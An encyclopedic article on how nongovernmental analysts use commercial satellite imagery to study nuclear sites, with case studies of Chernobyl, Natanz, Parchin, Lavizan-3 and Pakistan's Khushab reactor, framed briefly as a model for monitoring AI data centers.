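# Nongovernmental satellite analysis of nuclear programs as a model for monitoring AI

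## Who studies nuclear sites from space, and how

In nongovernmental satellite analysis of nuclear programs, people outside government use satellite images to find nuclear sites, measure them and track what happens there. These open-source analysts work in think tanks and universities, or alone at home, and use only material anyone can obtain, such as commercial images, news reports, company records and photographs on the internet. The practice took shape around 2000, when a private company began selling images sharp enough to tell a truck from a tank. Governments have since confirmed some of the analysts' findings, while others have proved wrong. A few groups now apply the same methods to the data centers where companies train and run AI models, and how far to trust their work depends a good deal on the track record of the nuclear analysis.

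### From Landsat to daily pictures

Only governments had images from orbit during the first decade of the space age, and only they had sharp ones for almost three decades after that. Ordinary buyers got their first images in 1972 from Landsat 1, a civilian American satellite with a resolution of 80 meters, meaning that each pixel covered a square of ground 80 meters wide. A city or an airport is easy to see at that resolution, but a reactor building may fill only one pixel. Landsat 4 improved the resolution to 30 meters in 1982. France launched SPOT-1 in early 1986 and sold black-and-white images at 10 meters. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* (2015), former weapons inspector Frank Pabian writes that this launch offered the first real, though still limited, prospect of using commercial images to check compliance with treaties.

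According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Commercial Newsgathering From Space* (1987), a study for the US Congress, a buyer could wait four to five weeks for a Landsat scene that the operator had not yet processed. The study also calculated that television networks would have had to spend $35,000 to $73,000 on every story to pay for a satellite owned by the news media with 5-meter resolution.

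Commercial satellite imaging depended on law as well as money. According to *Commercial Satellite Imagery Comes of Age* in Issues in Science and Technology, Congress set up licenses for private imaging satellites in 1984, but no American company held one until 1993. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, American firms could sell images as fine as one meter, but their licenses let the government order them to stop collecting or releasing pictures, a power known as shutter control. In late September 1999, the company Space Imaging launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with one-meter resolution. Ikonos recorded a hundred pixels in the area that SPOT had covered with one. A round foundation 30 meters across was three pixels wide in a SPOT image, and hard to distinguish from a square one, but thirty pixels wide in an Ikonos image.

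In early 2000, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite with a digital camera that had a resolution better than two meters. By 2015, Pabian counted nearly 30, the best of them at 31 centimeters. A single archived frame had once cost $3,000 to $4,000, but by 2015 a buyer could get 25 square kilometers for $350. Google Earth, which appeared in 2005, offered many older images for free. According to Matt Korda, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, several companies now sell images at 25 centimeters or better, enough to see people (*Eyes in the Sky*, 2026). He also writes that large fleets now image the entire globe at 50 centimeters every day. That is probably an overstatement. The daily global images come from Planet Labs, whose small satellites Pabian rated at three meters. Fleets with half-meter cameras can return to a chosen spot every day, which is not the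 same as photographing every spot. Analysts can use the coarse daily images to notice new construction, but they need finer ones to see what is being built.

Resolution is only a rough guide to what an image will show, because contrast also matters. A road narrower than a pixel can show up as a line if it is much brighter than the ground beside it. The Great Wall of China is built of the surrounding rock, so it disappears in some of Landsat's color bands. In one search in the Andes, volunteers using 50-centimeter images saw the tracks of two lost hikers in the snow.

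### Chernobyl, 1986

The 1986 Chernobyl accident was the first nuclear story that journalists checked from space, and it also produced the first well-known misreading of satellite images. Reactor 4 exploded on April 26, and the Soviet government said nothing until the evening of April 28. Landsat 5 passed over on April 29, and its infrared data showed the burning core as a bright spot, according to the US Geological Survey's *Landsat Played Role in Confirming 1986 Chernobyl Disaster*. ABC News used SPOT satellite images to confirm the accident independently. NOVA's *Spy Photos That Made History* describes this as the first such use of commercial images by a news organization.

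A report then followed that a second reactor had melted down, but only one was burning. At an Office of Technology Assessment workshop that December, a panelist blamed the press for the mistake and explained how a competent analyst would have avoided it. A reactor of this kind needs a cooling pond and returns warmed water to it, and nobody had looked for a second reactor's outflow. One participant recalled that the number of damaged reactors was hard to judge from the images with the finest spatial resolution, but that the spectral data, which separate light by wavelength, immediately showed a single fire.

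The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Secrecy Blamed for Exaggerated American Reports on Chernobyl Disaster* traces the story to a Pentagon official, who told news agencies on April 30 that satellite photographs suggested a second meltdown. Other American officials quickly knew he was wrong, and the Pentagon softened the account the same day, but newspapers still put the story on their front pages on May 1. Later accounts, including Dehqanzada and Florini's *Secrets for sale* (2000), list the episode only as a media blunder, which understates the official's responsibility.

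The newsrooms had nobody who understood reactors. One journalist told the workshop that he had spent all day trying to get the Chernobyl images, and that when they arrived nobody around him could interpret them. The image-processing company he called for help was used to working with geologists and offered to send someone the following week.

### The groups

Specialist groups have since filled that gap. According to the 2019 Defense One essay *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy*, 17 major groups or individuals track illicit nuclear work, including a coin dealer in Tennessee who maps North Korea in the evenings. Six organizations produce much of the published work.

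The Institute for Science and International Security (the Institute), led by David Albright in Washington, concentrates on reactors and enrichment plants, especially in Iran. The Federation of American Scientists, also in Washington, counts the warheads and missiles of the nuclear-armed states. Jeffrey Lewis's team at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute in Monterey, California, became known for working out where photographs and propaganda videos were shot. Three more groups write mainly about North Korea: 38 North, a website of the Stimson Center; Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS); and the Open Nuclear Network in Vienna, whose stated aim is to keep misjudgment from leading to nuclear war.

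In 2010 Hans Kristensen and Robert S. Norris of the Federation estimated the American stockpile at 5,100 warheads. Just as they were about to publish, the Obama administration declassified the actual number, 5,113. The result is impressive, but Korda makes clear that Kristensen's work draws on budget documents, treaty data and freedom-of-information requests as well as images. No country with a secret program supplies such documents or data. Korda adds that most people in the field, himself included, taught themselves. That is a weakness because, according to Dehqanzada and Florini, beginners are wrong far more often than they are right.

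### One analysis, step by step

A small case from Iran that Pabian worked through himself shows most of what an analyst does. The tip came in October 2014, when an Iranian news agency reported that the head of the country's atomic energy organization had visited a nuclear waste store under construction near the town of Anarak. Knowing the town shrinks the search to an area that one person can scan by eye. In Google Earth's latest image, from July 2013, Pabian found a candidate, a large isolated building with a new paved road and a separate entrance post.

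He then looked for more pictures in the catalog of DigitalGlobe, an American seller of satellite images, which offered small previews for free. From early 2014, the catalog held a series of images centered on exactly this spot, which meant that someone else was interested in it. He bought a sharper picture from April 2014 through a phone app for $10.

Put in order, the images showed how the site had changed over time. Construction was under way by October 2011, and previews from March and May 2015 showed further changes, such as a new blue roof on a small building. Comparing images in this way can show only that work began some time between the last image of empty ground and the first image of a building site. Radar satellites can add to this history, and because they send out their own pulses, they work at night and through cloud. A computer overlays two radar images taken from the same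 flight path and marks where the surface has changed. Korda explains that this can show an analyst that heavy vehicles may have used a dirt road that looks unchanged in an ordinary photograph.

Analysts next measure the structures in the image. They read lengths and widths directly from it. The main building at Anarak, for example, was 75 meters by 25. They calculate heights from shadows. On flat ground, the height of a stack equals the length of its shadow times the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so the height and the shadow length are equal when the sun is at 45 degrees.

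To work out what the building is for, the analyst relies on signatures, which are outwardly visible features that point to what a site does. Pabian judged that the Anarak building had the features of a secure storage vault, on dry, stable ground out of reach of flash floods. The news report was consistent with that judgment, but he had no ground truth, meaning independent evidence such as an inspection or a photograph from inside.

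A site near Shiraz, in southwestern Iran, shows how an analyst could mistake an innocent site for a suspect one, an error called a false positive. Iran had told inspectors that it would build a research reactor in Shiraz, and Google Earth showed a deep, circular excavation near the city, with concrete work much like the early stages of a reactor that Iran was building at Arak. Visitors' photographs posted online and the builders' own web pages showed that it was the foundation of a round, 30-story hotel. Pabian describes this as a mistake that an analyst could have made, but Defense One lists it among the errors that amateurs actually published.

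For the last step, publication, Pabian recommends the word "suspect" for claims made with low confidence, "possible" for medium and "probable" for high. He warns that readers will take a claim without any such word as certain. He is not quite consistent himself, since he labels the waste store at Anarak "possible" in one place and its location "likely" in another.

### What a reactor shows and an enrichment plant hides

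Reactors are the easier target because they give off so much heat. Analysts look for cooling towers and their plumes, a cooling pond, or warm water running into a river, which thermal sensors can detect. Nuclear and coal-fired power stations both have a generator hall, a switchyard and power lines, but a coal plant also has black heaps of fuel, conveyors and smokestacks, while a nuclear plant has a ventilation stack. During construction, the reactor's round foundation and later its dome are often visible. A reactor that makes plutonium for weapons may have no generators. Its cooling equipment is then the best outward clue to its heat output in thermal megawatts (MWt), which limits how much plutonium it can make. Images cannot show how long the operators leave the fuel in the core, so even a good estimate of heat output gives only a range for the amount of plutonium produced.

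An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium, usually with rows of spinning centrifuges. From above, the halls that hold the centrifuges look like any other large industrial shed, so the useful signs are secondary features such as ventilation, an electrical substation, cooling units, fences, and sometimes the burial of the halls. Iran hid several of these signs at its underground plant at Natanz. Pabian describes buried utility lines, a substation inside a building that resembled a workshop, and a vehicle entrance under a false warehouse. Burying a hall is itself a strong sign, but it is visible only while the pit is open.

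Satellite images of the enrichment plant at Yongbyon in North Korea can show signs that its centrifuge halls are running, but not how many centrifuges are inside. A Landsat thermal image from September 2014, with a resolution of only 100 meters, showed a warm patch at one corner of the enrichment building. Pabian and others looked at that corner in sharper images and found two banks of small cooling units, one for each of the two centrifuge halls. An image from January of that year showed white deposits beside both banks, probably frozen vapor, so both halls may have been running by then. The usual figure of about 2,000 centrifuges per hall comes from the American physicist Siegfried Hecker, whom the North Koreans let into the first hall in 2010. The figure for the second hall is inferred from the building's matching appearance.

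### The inspectors

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna can enter places that satellites cannot see into. States with IAEA safeguards agreements declare their nuclear material, and the inspectors visit the declared sites to check that none of the material is used for weapons. They count and weigh the material, take samples and install cameras. The agency has also had its own satellite imagery unit since 2001, which it uses to plan visits and to watch sites between them.

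According to Pabian, the agency may photograph any declared site from space but reportedly may not search a whole country for undeclared ones unless other information first points to a place. Outside analysts can search wherever they like and publish what they find, and the agency can then ask the government concerned for an explanation or a visit. An inspector inside the building can establish in a day what outsiders have argued over for years, but without access the argument may continue. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and none has been inside the halls at Yongbyon since.

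## Iran, 2002 to 2015: Natanz, Parchin and Lavizan-3

How quickly inspectors got inside explains much of the difference between three Iranian cases. They visited the enrichment plant at Natanz ten weeks after outside analysts published the first pictures of it, and determined what it was. At Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, they waited more than three years to enter one building while analysts argued over images of its surroundings. At a site in Tehran that an exile group called Lavizan-3, the analysts found their own witness.

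### Natanz

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building two secret nuclear sites, one near Arak and the other near Natanz, about 40 kilometers southeast of Kashan. The group described the Natanz site as a fuel fabrication plant, which only turns uranium into reactor fuel, rather than an enrichment plant, which can also make the material for a bomb.

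The group gave only a rough location. David Albright and his colleague Corey Hinderstein searched DigitalGlobe's archive around it and found an image from September 16. CNN broadcast the pictures on December 12, and the Institute published its assessment that the Natanz site was unlikely to hold a fuel fabrication plant and possibly held an enrichment plant, most likely one with gas centrifuges. Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, credits Hinderstein as the first to say publicly that it was a centrifuge plant. The Institute also identified a heavy-water plant under construction near Arak. Some reactors that are good at making plutonium need heavy water, so the Institute looked for such a reactor but found none. Iran began building one nearby only later.

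In December the Institute gave little reasoning beyond the nature of the buildings and unnamed other sources. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003) described the features at length the following March. Two underground halls each measured about 190 meters by 170. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant needs thousands of them and a lot of floor space. A smaller underground building next to the halls would supply them with services. On the surface, six buildings stood inside their own security fence. Their roofs had no exhausts or skylights, and each pair of buildings had its own air conditioning. Albright and Hinderstein thought Iran assembled and tested its centrifuges there. The shape of the vehicle tunnel seemed to protect the plant against a direct hit by a bomb.

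By March, however, IAEA officials had toured the site, and the press had quoted American officials about it. Albright and Hinderstein therefore already knew much about the site when they wrote their fuller account. Some details in that account, such as walls more than two meters thick, came from those officials rather than from measurements of the image.

The date of the first image, September 2002, helped a great deal because the walls of the halls still stood in open pits and the inside of the service building was visible from above. By February 2003, when DigitalGlobe took the Institute's second image, a roof covered almost all of the service building and most of the access road was underground. Cranes and cement trucks were at work on the roofs of the main halls. Iran later covered the halls with earth. An analyst who bought a first image after that would have seen only the surface buildings,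 some of which Iran had disguised.

Albright and Hinderstein also estimated what the plant could produce. They allowed about one square meter of floor for each centrifuge, which put roughly 50,000 machines in the halls. Enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU). At up to 5 SWU per machine each year, the finished plant could produce up to 250,000 SWU a year, while the power reactors that Iran said it wanted would have needed about 600,000. They acknowledged that the size of the halls was consistent with Iran's claim that it wanted reactor fuel, but added that 10,000 SWU a year, 4 percent of the total, would be enough for three bombs. Iran told the IAEA that year that it planned more than 50,000 centrifuges at Natanz, which supported their count of machines. But their output estimate was too high, because Iran's first centrifuge model produced only about 1 SWU a year.

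They also warned that bombing Natanz, as Israel and the United States did in 2025, would not end the program. Iran's centrifuge workshops were scattered and could equip a small plant elsewhere that would be extremely hard to find.

In December 2002 the journalist Mark Hibbs reported in the newsletter Nuclear Fuel that American intelligence agencies had suspected an enrichment plant at Natanz for about a year, based partly on spy-satellite images and partly on Iran's purchases abroad. The agencies gave the IAEA the exact coordinates around the middle of 2002, before the exile group spoke publicly about the site, and a few people in Vienna began studying it on commercial images. Jeffrey Lewis, who retells Hibbs's report in Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), believes someone then leaked part of the story to the exiles, who got the details wrong.

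Lewis has no document that proves the leak, but American officials told Newsweek in 2005 that classified reports had contained all of the group's major revelations before the group made them public. A garbled leak would also explain why the exiles identified the right site but were wrong about its purpose. So would a source in Iran who knew about a big construction site but had only heard rumors about its use.

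The Institute added a picture that everyone could discuss. American intelligence officials had not wanted to reveal how they knew about Natanz. The day after the CNN broadcast, State Department spokesman Richard Boucher said that "Iran clearly intended to harden and bury that facility," as quoted in the Acronym Institute's *US Alleges Clandestine Nuclear Activity in Iran*. According to VOA's *State Department* (2002), the department said the commercial pictures reinforced its "already-grave" concerns.

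Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, was already trying to visit both sites, so the images did not prompt the inspectors' trip to Iran. Iran had just called off a visit he had planned for that same week. Iran acknowledged the plant in February 2003, according to Iran Watch's *Natanz*, and IAEA officials saw it on February 21. They found about 160 centrifuges connected in a pilot plant, with no uranium in them, and parts for a thousand more.

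Even then nobody had shown that Iran had broken its obligations. Its agreement with the IAEA required it to declare a new plant only six months before it brought in nuclear material. If Iran was telling the truth and no uranium had passed through the machines, keeping the plant secret was not a violation, as the Carnegie Endowment (2003) pointed out. The commercial images had helped draw attention to the subject, but the evidence of a violation came from samples taken inside a Tehran workshop called Kalaye Electric, where inspectors found particles of enriched uranium from work that Iran had hidden. In October 2003, under threat of referral to the UN Security Council, Iran promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. It resumed enrichment in 2006.

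### Parchin

In November 2011 the IAEA reported that, according to a member state, Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building at Parchin in 2000 to contain test explosions. The dispute over Parchin was about this chamber, which satellites could not see inside the building. The IAEA thought it could contain explosions of up to 70 kilograms of high explosive. In one common type of nuclear weapon, high explosive squeezes a core of uranium from all sides. Designers can test the explosive with natural uranium, or with none, before using any bomb material.

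Parchin covers about 40 square kilometers and has hundreds of buildings. Inspectors had been there in 2005, but Iran had made them choose one section, and they had not asked for this building. In January 2012 the IAEA told Iran the exact location it wanted to visit. Commercial satellite images then showed a burst of activity that Open Briefing's *Recent nuclear developments at PMC, Iran* calls unprecedented.

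An April 9 image showed liquid, presumably water, running from the suspect building or something beside it, and a row of unidentified objects outside. By late May two smaller buildings had been demolished and machines had moved earth nearby. The rubble of one was gone by the summer, and the Institute's *Activity at Parchin Explosive Testing Site Continues* reports no trace of that building or of the roads inside the fence. An August 15 image in the Institute's *New Phase of Suspect Activity at Parchin Site* shows a tent-like material covering the suspect building and part of its neighbor. Rebuilding then began, and Albright and Avagyan (2012), in *Update on Ongoing Construction at the Parchin High Explosive Test Site*, reported a nearly finished new security perimeter in December.

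The timing, so soon after the IAEA's request, and Iran's past behavior led the Institute to suspect that Iran was removing evidence. Lewis was also suspicious. In Arms Control Wonk's *Say “Landscape Architect” in Farsi* (2012), he posted photographs of a Tehran park that had once been a site of Iran's secret weapons program.

Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, thought the same images showed a building project. In June, he answered the claims about moved earth in *Kelley on Parchin* (Kelley, 2012). He gave a fuller rebuttal in January 2013 in *The International Atomic Energy Agency and Parchin*, a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

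Kelley began with the three areas where the Institute thought machines had moved earth, and he placed nearly all of that ground outside the fence. In the southern area he saw a field with straight edges that looked like the start of a foundation. The middle area still had the half-dead planted trees that had appeared in images for over ten years. The northern area was a dump where trucks had been leaving soil since at least March 2000. The ground right beside the suspect building, where any contamination would have been worst, was untouched.

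By January Kelley had to narrow this claim. Iran had bulldozed about 25 hectares by then, including ground east of the building, so he based his argument on the western side, where Iran had removed only some parking pads. He also doubted that moving soil would hide anything. All soil contains natural uranium, so he expected inspectors to take their samples indoors. *Taking Stock and Moving Forward* (Albright and Avagyan, 2013) gave a counterexample from Syria, where inspectors had found a significant number of man-made uranium particles in sandy soil at a bombed site.

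The IAEA counted five demolished buildings and the Institute two. Kelley accepted only one, a garage that he thought was in the way of a new road, and wrote that another small structure on the list was still standing in the latest image. If he meant the smaller of the Institute's two, the images in between explain the disagreement. According to Albright and Avagyan, Iran had demolished that building by the end of May and rebuilt it by January 17, so someone who compared only the first and last images would have missed the demolition.

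Kelley had the better explanation for the covered buildings. News reports had described pink tarpaulins that might be hiding demolition. Kelley recognized the material as sheets of styrofoam insulation, pointed to more of it stacked on the ground, and noted that workers later put new roofs on both buildings. The physicist Yousaf Butt supported him in a post, *Pretty in Pink* (Butt 2013). But insulating the buildings did not rule out cleaning them, and Kelley himself allowed that the work "might include attempts to clean it inside."

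Neither of his two pieces mentions the water. The Institute suspected that it came from an object near the building, and that object had moved by the next image. Washing out a contaminated room could produce such a stream, but so could a leaking tank on a building site.

A berm, a small bank of earth, also stood between the suspect building and its neighbor. The IAEA read it as a sign that Iran had probably used high explosives in the chamber. Kelley replied that the berm was one of the smallest at Parchin, protected only a narrow angle, and could just as well be there to stop the beam of an industrial X-ray machine. That alternative is less innocent than he made it sound, because weapon designers use powerful X-ray flashes to photograph implosions.

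Kelley's most basic objection was that the chamber might not exist and would be of little use if it did. By his estimate it would have weighed more than 300 tonnes, about as much as the pressure vessel of an early power reactor, and few companies in the world could make one. The man said to have designed it had supposedly done so in 1999 or 2000, which left almost no time to build it. The only public evidence for it was a simple computer drawing based on an eyewitness's account. The chamber was also too large for the smallest weapons tests and too small for a full-scale one, and countries had normally done such tests in the open or in tunnels.

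Albright and Avagyan answered that the Soviet, American and British weapons programs had all used chambers for such tests, and that Iran had a good reason to want one, because it would hide the tests from satellites and keep telltale dust from drifting off the site. An adviser with decades of experience in such experiments had calculated for them that a scaled-down test would need about 50 kilograms of explosive, which was within the chamber's limit. A senior American official had also told them that the tests took place. Neither side's arguments here depended on satellite images.

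Albright and Avagyan's main practical point was that ordinary renovation could destroy evidence, whether or not Iran intended it to. Their example was Kalaye Electric, where Iran had rebuilt the building in which it had run a small set of connected centrifuges. Inspectors later found no enriched uranium in that building, although Iran afterward admitted that it had done significant enrichment there. The particles that exposed the enrichment came from the ventilation system of a second building, which Iran had not cleaned properly, and inspectors could not count on a similar oversight at Parchin.

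The dispute took up much diplomatic attention. In August 2012 the Institute called on the IAEA's board to refer Iran to the Security Council for more sanctions unless Iran addressed the questions about weapons work. Kelley thought that Parchin had become a distraction from talks on the nuclear program as a whole, and proposed that the Security Council negotiate a visit by a team from outside the IAEA. Albright and Avagyan objected that nobody had explained how to form such a team, and that sending one would undermine the IAEA's authority. The Institute later argued in *Parchin* that a long-term agreement could succeed only if inspectors got access to the site.

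The July 2015 agreement went ahead before the question was settled. Iran and the IAEA signed a separate plan to settle it by the end of the year. In August, opponents of the agreement in Washington were circulating new pictures of activity at Parchin, which emptywheel's *On Hiroshima Anniversary, Iran Deal Opponents Make One More Push* criticized. In September, Iranian technicians took dust samples in the building under the IAEA's monitoring. Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei as head of the agency in 2009, went inside and found it empty, with signs of recent renovation.

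The IAEA published its conclusions that December. The samples contained two particles of apparently processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The agency found that neither the samples nor the satellite images supported Iran's claim that the building was a chemical store. It also concluded that the work since February 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to check what had happened there. The Institute had therefore been right about the effect of the renovation. The inspectors could not say whether Iran had intended that effect, and they had not confirmed that the chamber had ever existed.

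The IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort toward a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. Critics of the Institute preferred the assessment's finding that the work "did not advance beyond feasibility and scientific studies," which a reader quoted in a comment on Arms Control Law's *Technical and Diplomatic Analysis of the IAEA PMD Report* (2015). The IAEA's board closed the file that month, and the nuclear agreement took effect in January 2016.

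In 2018 Israeli agents took a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. The New York Times, whose reporter saw part of it, described photographs of a giant metal chamber for explosives experiments at Parchin. If the photographs are genuine, Kelley was wrong to doubt that the chamber existed, though he may still have been right that it was poorly suited to those experiments. Albright, Heinonen and colleagues wrote in January 2019 that the files also described a plant for making uranium parts for several weapons a year, and that Iran had therefore got further than the IAEA believed in 2015. This is the Institute's interpretation of documents that Israel selected. The satellite images could not have shown how many tests Iran carried out in the building, or whether any involved uranium.

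### Exile tips and Lavizan-3

After Natanz, officials in Washington would always listen to the National Council, and it kept announcing secret sites. In 2005 it claimed that Iran had an underground laser enrichment plant, as Lewis recalled in Arms Control Wonk (2010). In September 2010 it announced an enrichment plant inside a mountain northwest of Tehran, but both the Pentagon and the Institute expressed doubts, according to Al Arabiya's *Dissidents unveil new secret Iran nuclear site* (2010). Lewis suggested at the time that Iran was digging empty tunnels to confuse observers. If so, a picture of a tunnel entrance proves very little. In April 2011 the group named a factory that it said made centrifuge parts. Albright and Stricker, in *New Claims on Iran Nuclear Program Questionable*, objected that the group had offered no evidence and that some of its assertions were highly questionable.

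Such tips are still worth checking, because an informant can name a place that analysts could not have found by searching. The exiles' wrong description of Natanz did no lasting harm, because the Institute took the location from them and worked out the site's purpose itself. But the group also wanted the Iranian government to fall, and its announcements could do damage even if they were false. After the group made another claim, Hibbs (2013) wrote in *Nooks and Crannies in Iran* that news of a new underground site would be "poison" if relations between Washington and Tehran were improving.

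In early 2015, negotiators had until March 31 to agree on the outline of a nuclear deal with Iran, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was about to speak against it in Congress. On February 24, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, told reporters in Washington that Iran had been enriching uranium since 2008 with two advanced types of centrifuge at Lavizan-3, the group's name for a site beneath the northeastern suburbs of Tehran. The buildings above it officially belonged to Matiran, a company that processed passports and identity cards.

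The group's satellite images came from Google Maps, according to AFP's *Iran opposition unveils 'secret' Tehran nuclear site* (2015). They showed only that a site existed at that address, which nobody disputed. The group also had a photograph of a massive door, which it said was lined with lead against radiation. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the claim could not be immediately verified. The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran group's 'secret nuclear site'* noted that the group offered no proof of nuclear activity, and that its informants could not say how many centrifuges there were or how far they had enriched the uranium.

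The picture of the door was the first piece of evidence to be discredited. Within about a day, an online article pointed out that the same picture appeared on the website of Ganjineh Mehr Pars, an Iranian company that sells vault doors. The exiles' Washington office, NCRI-US, replied in *Iran regime's hysteric reaction to NCRI* (2015) that the company had made the door for Lavizan-3, that NCRI-US's own sources had supplied the picture, and that the company had only recently posted it as a product sample. The reply quoted a company brochure that listed nuclear facilities among the places where such doors were useful.

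The group's reply weakened its case. The group said the photograph was taken in the company's workshop before the door was delivered, so the picture could not show what was underground in Tehran. A brochure recommending the door for nuclear sites is hardly evidence that a particular customer had such a site. Lead also made little sense at an enrichment plant, because it stops gamma rays, whereas uranium gives off mainly alpha particles, which a few sheets of paper will block.

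That last point comes from Phil Baxter, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech who went through the satellite images for Lewis (Baxter (2015), in *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story*). Baxter listed features that an underground enrichment plant should have but this site lacked. He found no electrical substation or high-voltage line. Underground halls need ventilation, and warm exhaust air melts snow, but winter images showed no bare patches. No tunnel was big enough for trucks. He saw no motor vehicles on the grounds in more than a dozen images taken over ten years. The surface above the supposed halls had not changed since 2004, although the exiles said that Iran had built the site between 2004 and 2008.

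These arguments vary in strength. Baxter wrote that an advanced centrifuge draws 400 to 1,000 amps, which cannot be right for a single machine, since a centrifuge uses roughly as much power as a light bulb or two. A full enrichment plant needs a substation, but a laboratory with a few dozen centrifuges could run on an ordinary city supply, and research was a large part of what the group alleged. Baxter conceded the same point about the missing truck tunnel. The lack of vehicles is even weaker evidence, because a dozen pictures show only a few moments in ten years and a business that makes identity cards needs deliveries too.

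The undisturbed ground is his best evidence. The exiles said that cranes had lowered the doors and a Land Rover down an elevator shaft to the halls. Digging four underground halls on that scale would require disposing of the earth and bringing heavy equipment to the site for months. Miners could have dug from inside one of the buildings without breaking the surface, but some sign of the work would probably have been visible in four years of images.

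Lewis and the journalist Paul-Anton Krüger also found someone who had recently visited the site and who confirmed that it was a facility for making identity documents, as Iran had said. This account is weaker evidence than an inspection, because Lewis did not name the visitor, and a visitor to the offices might not have seen a hidden basement. But it agreed with the images, and by then the exiles' only remaining evidence came from informants whom they would not name either.

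The affair had little visible effect on the talks. The Tower noted that American officials declined to comment on the claim. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which favored an agreement, said of the National Council that "they've been right and they've been wrong," and argued that anyone worried about secret sites should want a deal that let inspectors into them. The negotiators announced an outline of the agreement on April 2. The final version in July included a procedure for suspect sites, under which Iran could resist a request for access for no more than 24 days.

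## Two overestimates: Pakistan's Khushab reactor and China's tunnels

At Natanz the Institute was about right on the number of centrifuges, but its estimate of each one's output was up to five times too high. Such errors are easy to make because an image shows a structure's size but not how much it can produce. Two larger overestimates followed. In 2006 the Institute correctly identified a new plutonium reactor in Pakistan but apparently put its power at least ten times too high. In 2011 a Georgetown University group studied China's missile tunnels, which are real, and suggested that China might have ten times as many nuclear warheads as most experts thought.

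### The ring at Khushab

Pakistan has made plutonium for weapons at Khushab, in Punjab province, since 1998. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA does not inspect the site. The first reactor there has an estimated power of about 50 MWt. The Institute checked that figure in *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000) and judged that the cooling towers could remove 50 to 100 megawatts of heat.

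Albright and Brannan (2006) announced the second reactor on July 24, in *Commercial Satellite Imagery Suggests Pakistan is Building a Second, Much Larger Plutonium Production Reactor*, while it was still under construction. Work had started some time after March 2000. An image from June 2005 showed the building without a roof and a round metal object about 5 meters across inside. Albright and Brannan took this for the reactor vessel, the tank that holds the fuel and heavy water, and estimated from its diameter that the reactor could run at more than 1,000 MWt, twenty times the power of the first.

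A reactor of this kind makes about 0.95 grams of weapon-grade plutonium for each megawatt of heat per day. The Institute assumed 220 days a year at full power, so the two possible sizes work out as follows:

- 1,000 MWt × 220 days × 0.95 grams = 209 kilograms a year
- 50 MWt × 220 days × 0.95 grams = about 10 kilograms a year

At the Institute's figure of 4 to 5 kilograms of plutonium per weapon, the larger reactor would produce enough for 40 to 50 weapons a year and the smaller one enough for about two.

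The July report did not explain how it derived the reactor's power from the vessel's diameter. Jeffrey Lewis admired the discovery but spent a few days trying to redo the calculation. He wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Pak Bomb Factory* (2006) that the images did not contain enough data for it. People he asked told him that reactors of the same type produce roughly the same heat per cubic meter of core. By that rule, a vessel three times as large as the old one in every direction would have 27 times the volume and produce about 1,400 MWt. But the image showed only the diameter of the new vessel, and the old one was hidden under a dome. Lewis suspected that somebody inside the government had helped.

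Albright and Brannan explained their reasoning on August 4 in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor*. They had compared the ring with the reactor vessels at Savannah River in South Carolina, which were about as wide. The Savannah River reactors, which made plutonium for American weapons, started in the mid-1950s with a nominal power of about 300 MWt. Their operators soon raised it to between 500 and 1,000 MWt, and within a decade to more than 2,000 MWt. Heavy water is expensive, so the Institute assumed that Pakistan would want as much power as possible from each tonne. An unnamed expert on such reactors told the Institute that, on this assumption, more than 1,000 MWt was a straightforward estimate. The paper also mentions "knowledgeable sources" who had seen images of both Khushab vessels, so Lewis was probably right about the help.

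The comparison was weak even if the ring was the vessel. Savannah River's reactors had run across a sevenfold range of power in vessels of about the same size, and Pakistan had never run a reactor near the upper end of that range. The Institute did write that the reactor was "capable of" 1,000 MWt and that the estimate was uncertain without confirmation from Pakistan. But the Washington Post put the story on its front page with 40 to 50 bombs a year in the headline.

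### Vessel or shield

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the Institute had mistaken a radiation shield for the reactor vessel. In *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (Cochran, 2006), he agreed that the ring was about 5 meters wide and that the size of the vessel is a better guide to a reactor's power than the size of the building. But he expected Pakistan to lower a smaller vessel into the ring later.

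His main evidence came from the drawings of older heavy-water reactors. Canada's NRX reactor, which ran at 42 MWt, had a vessel only 2.7 meters across. A thick layer of graphite around the vessel reflected escaping neutrons back into the fuel, and a concrete shield with an inner diameter of about 5.3 meters surrounded the graphite. India's CIRUS reactor, a 40 MWt copy of NRX, had two rings of cast iron around its graphite, each about 15 centimeters thick. Together they spanned diameters from about 4.7 to 5.4 meters, which matched the ring at Khushab.

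The Institute had argued that the metal in a concrete shield would be wire and reinforcing bars, and that anything more substantial must be the vessel. The iron rings at CIRUS were a counterexample. The CIRUS vessel was made of thin aluminum, because a thick wall would have absorbed too many neutrons. India's larger Dhruva reactor had a stainless steel vessel with walls 2 to 6.5 centimeters thick. The ring at Khushab looked thick and dark in an image whose pixels were 70 centimeters wide, more than ten times the thickness of Dhruva's walls.

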